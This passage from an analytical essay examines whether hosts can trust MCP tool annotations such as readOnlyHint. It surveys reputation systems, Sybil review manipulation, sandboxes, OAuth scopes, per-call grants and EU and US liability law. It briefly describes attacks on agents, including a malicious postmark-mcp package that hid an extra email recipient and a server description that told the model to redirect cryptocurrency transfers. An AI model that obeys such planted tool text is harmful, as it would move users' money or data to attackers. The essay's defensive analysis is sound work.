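Low reporting also weakens deterrence because it brings *q* in the earlier inequality close to zero. A publisher can expect complaints about a tool that crashes, but may never hear about one that occasionally deletes a duplicate contact. Low reporting also hurts honest publishers, because complaints are one of the few ways they can learn that an annotation is wrong.

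### Shared incident reports

One confirmed incident is more informative than many satisfied users, so a host should block the affected versions rather than average the incident into a score. If each of postmark-mcp's 1,643 downloads counted as a good report, adding one bad report would lower its beta score only from 0.9994 to 0.9988.

A host could check a shared database of malicious packages each time it starts a local server. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), the entry for postmark-mcp, gives the package's name, the first malicious version and a short account of the theft in a format that programs can read. Such a check would have helped users who still had the package, because removing it from npm did not remove installed copies.

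The entry appeared nine days after the malicious release, and the publisher had already deleted the package. It helped limit the damage from old copies but could not protect the first users. The entry also covers malicious code, and a careless `readOnlyHint` isn't malicious. A useful report about `sync_contacts` would need to record the tool's version, the hash of its definition, the declared value and the observed effect. Other people could then repeat the test, which they can't do with a one-star rating.

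A remote server's version number doesn't reliably identify its code, so a report could specify only the period when the false declaration was in use.

### Signed reviews and ERC-8004

A signature can tie a review to a key and prevent anyone from altering it, but it doesn't show that the reviewer used the tool. The largest test of signed reviews so far is ERC-8004, a standard for recording the identity and reputation of AI agents on a blockchain. The wallet that submits a review signs the transaction, and nobody can erase the record.

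ERC-8004 rates agents rather than individual tools, although an agent's registration can list an MCP server, and a review can link to a file that names an MCP tool. In an earlier draft published by Ethereum, an agent had to sign a permission before a client could review it, so a dishonest publisher could have refused permission to anyone likely to complain. In the deployed version, according to Quicknode, anyone with a wallet can leave a review except the agent's owner or an approved operator. An owner can get around that rule by opening another wallet.

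*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines every review on three blockchains from the standard's launch in early 2026 to 13 May. It flags reviewers as probable Sybils when their first funds came from the same wallet, either directly or through other wallets.

| Blockchain | Reviewers flagged | Rated agents with no reviews left after removing flagged ones | Median cost of pushing an agent's score past 90 |
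|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 15.8% | $0.055 |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 77.9% | $0.0042 |
| Base | 90.6% | 86.8% | $0.0027 |

Shared funding does not prove coordination, because one wallet, such as a currency exchange's, can send money to strangers. Still, the reviews showed little sign of genuine use. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of reviews included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task or tool call. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the kind of transfer that the usual payment system for agents requires.

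The scoring rule made manipulation easier because the registry averages the values reviewers submit and accepts numbers far outside any sensible scale. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews and an average of 99.9. Xiong and colleagues calculated that a single review of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero. The beta formula would prevent this because it counts each review as one good or bad report. An attacker would then need about 1,552 bad reviews to bring the agent down to a newcomer's score. Those reviews would cost only about $4 in total at Base's prices.

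Xiong and colleagues recommend using a median or trimmed average, limiting each reviewer's influence, and grouping wallets with the same source of funds. They also want each review to refer to a real payment or task, and want it to cost more to influence a score when more money is at stake. They have not tested these changes. A payment requirement alone would be easy to evade, since a publisher can pay their own agent from another wallet and keep the money. For MCP tools, the signed call records proposed in SEP-2787 could show that a call took place, but a publisher could generate these records by calling their own tool.

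### Limiting losses instead of scoring publishers

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) replaces the public score with limits on how much money participants are willing to risk on each other. An agent can pay a provider only if a chain of these limits connects them and has enough room for the payment. If honest agents together extend $20 of trust to an attacker's group, they can have at most $20 at risk there at any time. The attacker can't raise that limit by adding thousands of fake identities that trust each other, because payments from honest agents still have to pass through the same $20 of trust.

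In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, the amount at risk stayed within the limit. Approving a typical payment cost between $0.04 and $0.21. The system is still consistent with Douceur's result, because somebody has to choose the initial set of agents that everyone assumes to be honest.

AgentValve also depends on users noticing harm. A payment uses up part of the limit until the buyer gives feedback. Bad feedback removes that part permanently, while good or neutral feedback restores it. Buyers who don't notice that a tool has harmed them will restore the attacker's limit each time, and their losses can add up to far more than $20. The limit also applies only to payments. A free `sync_contacts` would never reach it, and the price of a paid version would not reflect the value of the father's telephone number.

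## Enforcing a declaration instead of believing it

AgentValve limits what a dishonest provider can take, so users don't have to judge the provider's honesty precisely. A host can treat effect declarations in a similar way. If `sync_contacts` is declared read-only, the host can restrict it to reading contacts. The tool still works as before if the declaration is true, but it can't delete the father's number if the declaration is false.

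Enforcement also changes what a publisher gains by lying. A false `readOnlyHint` removes prompts if the host merely believes it, but breaks the tool if something enforces it. An honest publisher who made a mistake learns about it from the error.

### Hints and contracts

The Model Context Protocol maintainers write that "hints inform decisions; contracts enforce them." A host may skip a confirmation prompt because of a hint, but the hint doesn't restrict what the tool's code can do. A contract needs something outside the tool that can refuse an action. The maintainers advise that if an annotation is useful only when it is true, the authorisation layer, the transport or the runtime should provide the guarantee. They report that developers of autonomous agents already see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxing instead.

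None of the trust models enforces a tool's declaration. As Gaire and colleagues note, checking a tool's provenance shows that it is authentic but does not limit what it can do. For the effects it covers, enforcement directly lowers *p* in the rule for skipping prompts to the chance that enforcement fails, whoever the publisher is.

### A read-only credential

`sync_contacts` needs a credential to reach an address book. With OAuth, the credential is a token with one or more scopes, each permitting a set of operations. Google's *Class PeopleServiceService.Scope* reference page describes one scope for its contacts service as "See and download your contacts" and another as "See, edit, download, and permanently delete your contacts". Google's *Method* page for deleting a contact lists the second scope as required. If the address book were Google's and the user had granted only read access, Google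 would refuse the deletion.

The tool could still download every contact and send the list elsewhere, because this requires only read access. Google also has no scope that allows a tool to add contacts but not delete them. A tool that adds contacts and truthfully declares `destructiveHint` false must therefore still have permission to delete them.

A third-party remote server typically involves two tokens. The client presents one to the server, and the server presents another to the address-book company. (MCP forbids servers from accepting tokens issued for other services.) The limit has to be on the second token, because the address-book company checks it and can stop the deletion. The developer's own server checks the first token, so a limit on that token works only if the developer is honest.

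If the company runs the MCP server itself, a single token may be enough. Under the Model Context Protocol authorisation rules, a server should answer a call that exceeds the token's scope with an "insufficient_scope" error naming the required scope. The client can then ask the user to grant it. A request for permission to delete contacts permanently warns the user far better than a prompt that shows only the name `sync_contacts`.

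However, the client is supposed to request the new scope along with all the earlier ones. Suppose the user grants write access so that another tool, `add_contact`, can work. The client then sends the wider token with later calls to `sync_contacts`, and the deletion succeeds. This happens because annotations describe individual tools, while a token usually covers a whole connection. A host could fix this by keeping two tokens and sending the read-only one whenever it calls a tool declared read-only.

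Often no suitable scope exists. GitHub's MCP server requires the same `repo` scope for listing issues as for creating or changing them. GitHub's newer fine-grained tokens can separate reading from writing. The server still shows every tool, but the API enforces the token's permissions (GitHub, 2026). Applications also request more access than they need. *OAuthHub* (2026) analysed 62 apps from Google's marketplace and found that the teaching platform Canvas requested full Google Drive permissions but only read files when students submitted assignments.

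Authorisation is optional in MCP, and many servers don't use it. *Exposed by Design* (2026) cites a scan of 7,973 public servers in which most lacked OAuth. Local servers usually take a key from the user's environment, and that key may give them all of the user's rights.

### Sandboxes and egress rules

A sandbox is an environment where the operating system blocks a program from accessing files, networks or other programs outside an allowed set. An egress rule limits which outside addresses a program can contact. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends that clients run local servers in a sandbox with minimal default privileges and let users grant more when needed.

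Suppose that `sync_contacts` runs on the user's own computer. The outcome depends on where the contacts are and how closely the limit matches the declaration:

| Limit | What happens when `sync_contacts` tries to delete a contact |
|---|---|
| Read-only token | The address-book company refuses |
| Sandbox without network access | The tool cannot reach the company, so it cannot read the contacts either |
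| Sandbox without file access, but with network access | The deletion succeeds, because the contacts are not on the computer |
| Egress rule that allows only the company's address | The deletion succeeds |
| Egress proxy that allows only read requests to that address | The proxy blocks the deletion |
| Read-only folder, if the address book is a local file | The operating system refuses |

An ordinary egress rule cannot enforce `readOnlyHint` here because reading and deleting use the same address. But it would stop the tool from sending the contacts directly to a stranger's server. The read-only token would not prevent that, so the two limits work well together.

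The proxy can block the deletion only if it can decrypt the traffic and recognise a write. Google's deletions use a distinct type of web request, DELETE, so a proxy could spot them easily. The proxy would need specific rules for a service that sends reads and writes as the same type of request.

### AgentBound's permissions for local servers

In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) built a system that gives local MCP servers permissions similar to those of Android apps. Each server has a manifest with a short description and a list of capabilities. These capabilities come from a fixed vocabulary of fewer than 20, such as reading files, deleting files, making outgoing connections, running commands and using the camera. The researchers derived the vocabulary from 16 uses of agents in the literature, which they mapped to Android permissions and compared with those of macOS.

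The manifest sets a server's maximum permissions, and the user narrows them. A server that declares file reading still needs the user to approve a particular folder, and one that declares network access needs the user to approve an address. If an agent requests a permission outside the manifest, AgentBound stops the server.

To enforce the permissions, AgentBound runs the server in a Docker container:

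1. It makes only the approved folders and environment variables available inside the container, with folders read-only where appropriate.
2. It installs the server's package while the network is still open.
3. It looks up the numerical addresses of the approved hosts, adds them to the container's firewall and blocks all other traffic.

The servers themselves need no changes. But because installation comes before the firewall, code that runs during installation could still contact other addresses.

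Developers can write the manifest themselves or have language models draft it. Bühler and colleagues generated manifests for 296 of the most popular servers on GitHub. For each server, GPT-5-mini read the code and documentation and produced five drafts, which GPT-5 merged into one. Of the 296 servers, 83.1% needed outgoing network access, 74.1% needed to read files and 49.3% needed to write them, so a sandbox that blocked the network would break most of them.

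The reported accuracy of the generated manifests is 80.9%, but this is based on few replies. The researchers sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers, and 74% did not reply. The reported percentages correspond to 17 acceptances, 4 rejections and 4 discussions still open. Leaving out the open discussions, 17 of 21 is 81%. Even if the developers who replied were typical, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 92%.

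Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The generated manifests agreed with theirs on 787 of 816 yes-or-no decisions, or 96.4%. Many of those decisions were easy, since few servers need a microphone. Only 28 of the 48 manifests (58%) matched completely. Bühler and colleagues count 23 of the 29 differences as omissions, which would make a server fail rather than give it too much power. (Their reported precision of 0.94 and recall of 0.96 suggest more excess permissions than that.)

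In tests with 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections, AgentBound blocked all the attacks from 8 servers, some from 1 and none from 5. It stopped a maps server that had secretly switched to an attacker's address. It missed a time server whose description told the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made with another server's tool, because the transfer used only permitted connections. The researchers wrote or checked the manifests for these tests, so the results show how well the sandbox works with a good policy.

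The container slows a server only slightly. In the published timings, it added between about 90 and 430 milliseconds to startup. Typical operations then took an average of 0.6 milliseconds longer on a Mac and 0.29 milliseconds longer on a Linux machine.

AgentBound would not protect the father's number from deletion if the address book were online. `sync_contacts` would declare outgoing network access, the user would approve the company's address, and AgentBound would let the deletion through. Its delete permission covers files on the computer, not records held by a service. Even for files, Bühler and colleagues note that an enforcement program may treat writing and deleting as one permission. Permissions also apply to a whole server, so if one tool needs to write to a folder, another tool on that server that falsely declares `readOnlyHint` can write there too.

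### Checking each call against a grant

Liu (2026) tested a finer-grained limit in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*. Before each call, a program called HCP looks for a grant that matches the caller, the operation, the scope and the particular resource. Some calls also need a person's approval, but approval cannot replace a missing grant. If no grant covers a deletion, a user who clicks "yes" by mistake does not authorise it.

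Liu compared HCP with a separately written gateway that follows the same rules. Both blocked all 18 scripted violations and completed all 25 legitimate tasks. Liu wrote the violations to match the rules, so the perfect score mainly confirms that the programs work as designed. Without these controls, a DeepSeek model achieved 4 of the attackers' goals in 24 tasks from AgentDojo, an existing test suite with simulated email and banking. Both programs blocked every attacker call. HCP added about 0.3 milliseconds to a typical file copy.

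HCP still relies on a declaration. Liu assumes that the adapter connecting each tool accurately declares its effects and the resource it will use. If the adapter for `sync_contacts` declared a read and then performed a deletion, HCP would approve the read and the deletion would follow. The host's developers can write or inspect the adapter themselves, which is better than relying on a stranger, but they can make the same mistake as the tool's publisher.

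### Who writes the policy

How well a limit protects the user depends on the policy that sets it. If the publisher supplies the policy, as in AgentBound's manifests or ETDI's permission lists, a dishonest publisher can request more than the tool needs. The request is visible, but the user still has to notice and refuse it.

The alternative is to derive the policy from another source. DCIChecker compares a description with the code, and *My Credentials, Please* (2026) also runs the code. Its program infers which files a tool should need from the tool's description and configuration, then tests whether attacker-controlled arguments can make the tool reach other files. This method led to the registration of two vulnerabilities in a server for the version-control program Git. However, an overly broad description would still make the policy too broad.

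Even an expert may find no single correct policy. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. For each task, Xu looked for the grant that permits it and as little else as possible. In 29.8–33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, which gives access to Microsoft 365 data, two or more grants were sufficient and none permitted everything another did. The share for Google was 3.2%. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so real agents may meet such cases more or less often.

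For example, an agent can read the details of a BigQuery project with either of two scopes. One permits 286 operations across 10 services, including changes to BigQuery data. The other is read-only but permits 565 operations across 27 services. A host that wants to enforce `readOnlyHint` should choose the read-only scope, but a host worried about leaks might prefer the first scope because it exposes less data.

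Models are not reliable enough to choose a grant alone. Xu offered six leading models a mixture of minimal and larger grants, and they picked a minimal one in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1% of the decisions, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

### Relying on the operator of a service

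A sandbox on the user's computer has no effect on a remote server because the server's code runs elsewhere. The host can still choose which tools to call, what data to send and which credentials to grant. Metere's system, for instance, allows only a fixed list of tools on each approved server. This prevents the model from calling unlisted tools, but a listed tool can still do more than it declares.

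Limits on the data itself have to come from the service. If the token for the address book is read-only, the user relies on the company that runs the service to refuse the deletion, and no longer needs to believe the developer of `sync_contacts`. This is usually an improvement, because the company already controls the data.

Operators can make mistakes too. A developer note from the database company Neon, reproduced in Glama's *Read-Only Mode Fix* (2026), describes a fault in its MCP server that let users whose tokens had only the `read` scope call tools such as `delete_branch`. This happened because the code always set its read-only flag to false. Neon fixed the fault in January 2026.

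A setting called "read-only" may also depend on the annotations it appears to enforce. GitHub's MCP server has such a mode, which about 17% of its users turn on, according to the MCP maintainers. Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* (2026) traced the mode through the source code and found that the server removes every tool whose `readOnlyHint` is not true. A call to a removed tool fails with the message "unknown tool". If GitHub had wrongly marked a write tool as read-only, that tool would remain available. Classmethod recommends combining the mode with a fine-grained token, so that GitHub's API would refuse the write.

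### Effects within the permission granted

A tool can do harm using only the permissions it legitimately needs. The malicious postmark-mcp package sent email through Postmark, so an egress rule would have had to allow Postmark's address. The package added a hidden recipient to the same request, and Postmark would have delivered that copy too. A scope for sending email would also have permitted it. Only a rule about recipients, enforced outside the package, could have caught the extra address.

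Liu's tests show the same limit for sensitive data. HCP checks whether a call may go to its destination, but by default it does not track where the text in the call came from. A model that has read a secret can therefore include it in a message to an approved recipient. Liu prevented this in tests by giving the model a sealed reference to the secret instead of the text, which works only if the model has not already seen the text elsewhere. A sandbox or scope on the user's side cannot stop a legitimate recipient from keeping the data they receive.

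The table below shows who can enforce common declarations. "Service" means the organisation that holds the data, and "neither" means that neither the service nor the host can enforce the declaration.

| Declaration | Who can enforce it | Means |
|---|---|---|
| A local tool does not change the user's files | Host | Read-only folders |
| A local tool connects only to named addresses | Host | Egress rule |
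| A tool does not change data held by a service | Service | Read-only scope or role |
| A tool adds to a service's data but never deletes | Service | Separate permission for adding, if one exists |
| Repeating a call to a service has no further effect | Service | Recognising and ignoring repeated requests |
| A third party's remote server contacts nobody else | Neither | None |
| A permitted recipient does not keep or pass on data | Neither | None |

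The host has some influence over the service's rows because it can request a narrower token or avoid repeating a call. For the last two rows, the host can only withhold the data or send it and rely on the recipient's word.

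## Who answers when a declaration is false

Where a host can't enforce a declaration, it has to rely on the publisher's word. A publisher has more reason to keep its word if breaking it is expensive. Whether anyone answers for a false declaration depends on four tests:

1. The user can name the person or organisation that made it.
2. The user can show that this party made this particular declaration, and that it applied at the time of the call.
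3. The user can show that the declaration was false.
4. A cost then falls on the party that made it.

The publisher escapes if the user fails at any step, so the chances multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user has a 90% chance of naming the publisher, then a 90% chance of proving what it declared, then a 20% chance of proving that the declaration was false, and that the publisher then pays $5,000. The publisher's expected cost is

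0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 × $5,000 = $810.

Identifying the publisher every time would raise this only to $900, while doubling the chance of proving the declaration false would raise it to $1,620. Signatures and verified names only help the user identify the publisher and prove what it declared.

### The same false declaration from five publishers

Suppose the agent calls `sync_contacts`, which its definition declares read-only, and a week later the user notices that their father's phone number is gone. The user's options depend on who published the definition.

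If the server is anonymous, the user has a web address, and perhaps a pinned copy of the definition and a log of the call. These may convince the user but not a stranger, because the user could have written the copy and the log. A recording of the encrypted connection has the same problem. Both ends of a TLS connection hold the same session keys, so the user could have forged the recording. The user can block the server immediately, and the developer then loses one user.

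A signature made with the developer's own key is better evidence because the user couldn't have forged it, but it doesn't identify the developer. Hosts can remove the key from their trusted lists within minutes, and the developer can replace it even faster.

A verified registry name identifies the GitHub account or domain it was published under. The publisher can't delete the server's record from the official registry, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation, and programs can normally still read the record after the registry's maintainers remove the server. The record doesn't include tool definitions, so to show what a tool declared, the user also needs a copy of the package, or a signed definition if the server is remote.

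The registry's maintainers ask people to report a malicious server to the package registry that distributes it, such as npm, and to open an issue on GitHub. They set themselves no deadline for removing it. Other catalogues may take even longer. In a 2025 discussion, *Data replication model, and fast takedown of nasty servers*, a member of the NuGet.org package registry team pointed out that these catalogues would have to keep polling the official registry to learn of a deletion.

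The operator of a reviewed directory may know the publisher's real name. OpenAI verifies that name and keeps a copy of the annotations, and Anthropic requires verified contact information. Anthropic can remove software at any time without liability to the developer, so it could delist a server within hours. Its policy also requires developers to verify that they own or control any service interface their server connects to. Read literally, this rule would keep the independent developer of `sync_contacts` out of the directory, because another company runs the address book.

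If the address-book company published the tool itself, the user has a contract with the company and knows to complain to it. A lawsuit could take years, but the support team might restore the number from a backup the same day, which is probably all the user wants.

| Publisher | Who the user can name | Evidence that survives | Sanction | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous server | Nobody | The user's own pinned copy and call log | The user blocks the server | Immediate, for one user |
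| Self-made signing key | An unknown keyholder | Signed definition | Hosts stop trusting the key | Minutes for each host, but a new key takes seconds |
| Verified registry name | An account or domain owner | Registry record, and the package if the user kept it | Removal, mainly for malware | No deadline; other catalogues follow later |
| Reviewed directory | Often a verified person or business | The directory's copy of the declaration, if it keeps one | Delisting | Hours if the operator acts, but no deadline |
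| First-party vendor under contract | A known company | Contract, documentation and the vendor's logs | Damages, or the end of the contract | Months or years in court |

The user could sue the publisher in any of these cases after finding out who it is. A court can sometimes order GitHub or a domain registrar to identify a customer, but few people would go to that expense over a telephone number.

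### Why proof of a statement is not proof that it was false

A signed definition shows that the developer declared `sync_contacts` read-only. To show that the declaration was false, the user needs evidence of what the tool did.

With a local server, the user can keep the package, run it on a copy of the address book that contains two John Murphys, and see whether one disappears. Anyone else can repeat the test or read the code. With a remote server, the code runs on the developer's machine, so the developer can fix it before anyone investigates. The user's log may contain only the call and a reply that a harmless tool could also have sent.

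The best evidence about a remote tool would come from the address-book company. If its records show that the developer's credential deleted the entry within seconds of the logged call, the developer has little left to dispute. Comparing the current address book with a copy from before the call gives weaker evidence, because it shows that the entry is gone but the user's phone or another app could have deleted it.

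A first-party vendor is easier to identify than an independent developer, but its false declarations may be harder to prove because the vendor holds the records that would show the mistake.

Once the user has proved the deletion, the tool's `readOnlyHint: true` declaration is plainly false. Its `destructiveHint: false` declaration is more debatable, because MCP, Anthropic and OpenAI define "destructive" differently.

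### Publishers who can't pay

A publisher can't lose more than it owns. If *L* is the total harm, *A* is the publisher's assets and *q* is the chance that the publisher has to pay, its expected cost is

q × min(L, A).

Suppose that `sync_contacts` deletes an entry for 200 people, that each loss is worth $500, and that *q* is 5%. The total harm is then $100,000. A large company would expect to pay $5,000, so it would gain by spending $1,000 on a review that found the fault. A student with $2,000 in savings would expect to pay only $100, so the same review would cost more than it saved. Verifying the student's name doesn't change this. Economists call it the judgment-proof problem, because a court judgment has little effect on someone who can't pay it.

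The student might still care about their reputation, or about the people who lost their contacts, but a host can't assume that being named deters a publisher. A directory could help by requiring insurance or a deposit. Anthropic's directory terms require neither, so a developer's promise to cover the company's losses is worth no more than the developer's assets.

### Deceptive practices in US law

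Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. The FTC, which enforces it, has used the same test for deception since 1983 and restated it in 2016 (FTC, 2016). A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to influence what they do or decide.

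The FTC could more easily challenge the description of `sync_contacts`, in which the developer tells users that the tool brings their contacts up to date but omits the deletion. The annotation is harder to fit to the test because the user never sees it. The FTC would have to argue that the developer misled the user by giving false information to the user's software. Materiality would be simple to show, since the annotation removed a decision that the user would otherwise have made. The test doesn't mention intent, so both careless and dishonest declarations could fail it. No court or FTC decision appears to have applied the test to a tool annotation.

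Even a clear violation might leave the user without a remedy. Individuals can't sue under Section 5, although many states have similar laws that let them. The FTC is unlikely to pursue one lost telephone number, but it might act on a pattern that affects thousands of people. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also ended the agency's usual way of getting court-ordered refunds.

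### Product liability in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products, and the injured person doesn't have to prove fault. Its definition of a product includes software, and its preamble makes clear that this covers software people use over a network or as a service. The directive can therefore apply to a remote server whose code never leaves the developer's machine.

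The directive applies to products placed on the EU market after 8 December 2026. A corrigendum of 7 May 2026 changed the date from 9 December. The directive therefore doesn't cover a server that its developer first offered commercially in November 2026, though courts may have to decide when a later release differs enough to count as a new product.

The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who shares `sync_contacts` on GitHub would not be liable under it, but a company that gives the same tool away to attract customers could be, because supplying software for free can still be a commercial activity.

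Only individuals can claim, not companies. They can claim for destroyed or corrupted data that they don't use professionally, which covers the father's number but not a sales team's contact list. The list of damage doesn't include leaks, so someone whose emails a server secretly copied, as postmark-mcp did, would usually need another legal basis, such as data protection law.

The user might recover little more than the cost of finding the number again, because compensation covers material losses, and distress only where national law allows it. Small claims do become easier in one respect, because claimants in Austria no longer have to bear €500 of property damage themselves (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

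Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its labelling and presentation, and the foreseeable effect of other products that people use with it. An annotation might count as labelling, and the host that acts on it is certainly a product that people will foreseeably use with the tool. But the user might not need the annotation to show a defect, because a tool that claims to update contacts and destroys one of them is arguably defective whatever its `readOnlyHint`. No court has ruled on either argument, since the directive does not yet apply to any product.

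The rules on evidence would help most with remote servers. A user who shows that a claim is plausible can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include code and logs. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the user shows that a defect is likely. The developer can try to rebut either presumption.

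A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the product went on the market. The directive removes this defence for software updates within the manufacturer's control, so the manufacturer can't use it if such an update makes a read-only tool start deleting entries. Users have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the party responsible, within an overall limit of ten years.

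If the developer is outside the EU, the user can claim against an importer or an authorised representative in the EU. If there is nobody in the EU to claim against, a distributor becomes liable unless, within a month of a request, it names such a party or its own supplier. The same rule covers some online platforms where consumers buy from traders. It is unsettled whether the rule covers a free directory of servers, but any directory it did cover would have a strong reason to know who its publishers are.

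The host's maker could also be liable. A manufacturer is liable for a defective component that someone connects to its product with the manufacturer's consent, and the directive's definition of a component includes digital services. A court might find consent where a company has reviewed a server and listed it for use in its own host. It might also decide that merely allowing a connection is not enough.

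### Which countries have adopted the directive

The Product Liability Directive generally binds private parties only through national law, which member states must pass by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before that deadline, the law firm Reed Smith reported in *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and that twelve other states had prepared drafts. It knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

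Germany's Bundestag passed its new product liability law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Nicolas reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) that from 9 December the German rules will cover apps and let consumers claim for lost data. In Austria, consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, and Januschewsky found that the government had still not put a bill before parliament by 4 December. An Austrian who loses data in January may have to rely on the older law.

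The national laws may also differ on points that matter for remote servers. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed a less demanding version of the "excessive difficulties" rule, which would make it easier for courts to presume a defect. Courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this, since it generally forbids member states from adopting stricter or more lenient rules.

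### Reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and connected devices. It doesn't compensate users, but it can put a failure on official record. As NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting gives the deadlines:

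- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem
- a full notification within 72 hours
- a final report within 14 days of a fix for a vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident

Under the European Union regulation, the manufacturer also has to inform affected users. An incident is severe if it harms, or could harm, the product's ability to protect important data or functions, or if it could introduce malicious code. If an attacker took over the developer's account and released a version of `sync_contacts` that stole contacts, the developer would have to report it. A badly designed clean-up of duplicates is probably not a security incident, although one could argue otherwise because the regulation mentions the integrity of data.

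The duty doesn't apply to most remote servers. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that the Commission's guidance covers software that users obtain and run on their own systems, but not software they only access remotely, unless it supports a covered product. The Commission published the guidance on 27 July 2026, and Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that it isn't legally binding. Orrick adds that free open-source software is generally excluded too, unless its publisher makes money from it another way. The operator of a remote `sync_contacts` could therefore owe compensation under the product liability directive without having to report anything under this act.

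The maximum fine is €15 million or, for a company, 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's Obligations for Open Source Software*. Small companies are exempt from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. The article on fines appears to take effect more than a year after the reporting duties, because only those duties and some rules on the bodies that assess products apply before 11 December 2027.

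### What directories and vendors disclaim

Catalogue operators accept little responsibility for the servers they list. Sitka Labs, which runs a marketplace for MCP servers, gives no warranty about the behaviour, output or reliability of any of them. Anthropic's directory terms forbid developers to suggest, without its written approval, that Anthropic endorses them. Anthropic also tells users to review each connector's privacy policy and data practices before connecting.

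Under these terms, a false annotation could well break a developer's promise to give Anthropic accurate information, but the developer makes no promise to the user. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) give the user a contract with Anthropic, not with its providers. Unless the publisher has separate terms with its users, the person who lost the telephone number may have no contract with the publisher, the only party that knew what the tool did.

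Publishers of open-source servers usually disclaim responsibility. The MIT licence, one of the most common, supplies software "as is" and excludes liability for any damage. Such clauses can defeat a contract claim, but they don't protect a publisher from liability under the product liability directive, which forbids contract terms that limit or exclude liability to the injured person.

### Whether the word "hint" excuses the publisher

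MCP's wording gives the developer of `sync_contacts` a defence. Under the protocol, every annotation is a hint, and hosts are not supposed to trust one from an untrusted server. The developer could argue that the host ignored this warning and caused the loss by skipping the confirmation.

The argument works well against the host's maker, whose programmers should have read the specification, but less well against a user who has never heard of it. Under the EU directive, a publisher's liability to the user stays the same even if a third party, such as the host's maker, contributed to the damage. The word "hint" could still affect whether a court considers the tool defective, since that depends on what people are entitled to expect. The word does little to excuse a deliberate lie, because calling a statement a hint affects how far others should rely on it, not whether its author believed it.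 No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the point.

A vendor can also give up the defence by promising what the tool will or won't do. Its documentation could state that `sync_contacts` never changes or deletes a contact, and its contract could add that the company will restore any data altered by a tool marked read-only and pay for the loss. A customer would then have to prove only the deletion, not what a hint means. Documentation alone gives the customer less certain protection, because many contracts exclude statements made outside them, and most cap damages.

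Anthropic already imposes a similar duty on some publishers. Connectors for finance, law, medicine and insurance must not enable irreversible or high-consequence actions without the user's explicit confirmation. The duty covers what the connector does, so a publisher cannot excuse a breach by saying its declaration was only a hint, although it owes the duty to Anthropic.

A host can also learn more from a promise to pay than from a free annotation, because the promise is riskier for a careless vendor. Suppose two vendors each offer $500 for every contact deleted by a tool they declared read-only, and each handles 100,000 calls. A careful vendor whose tool deletes a contact once in a million calls expects to pay $50, while a careless one whose tool does so once in a thousand expects to pay $50,000 and would be unwise to make the offer. A host could therefore give more weight to `readOnlyHint`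 from a vendor that backs it with money, provided the vendor can pay and its customers can prove the deletions.
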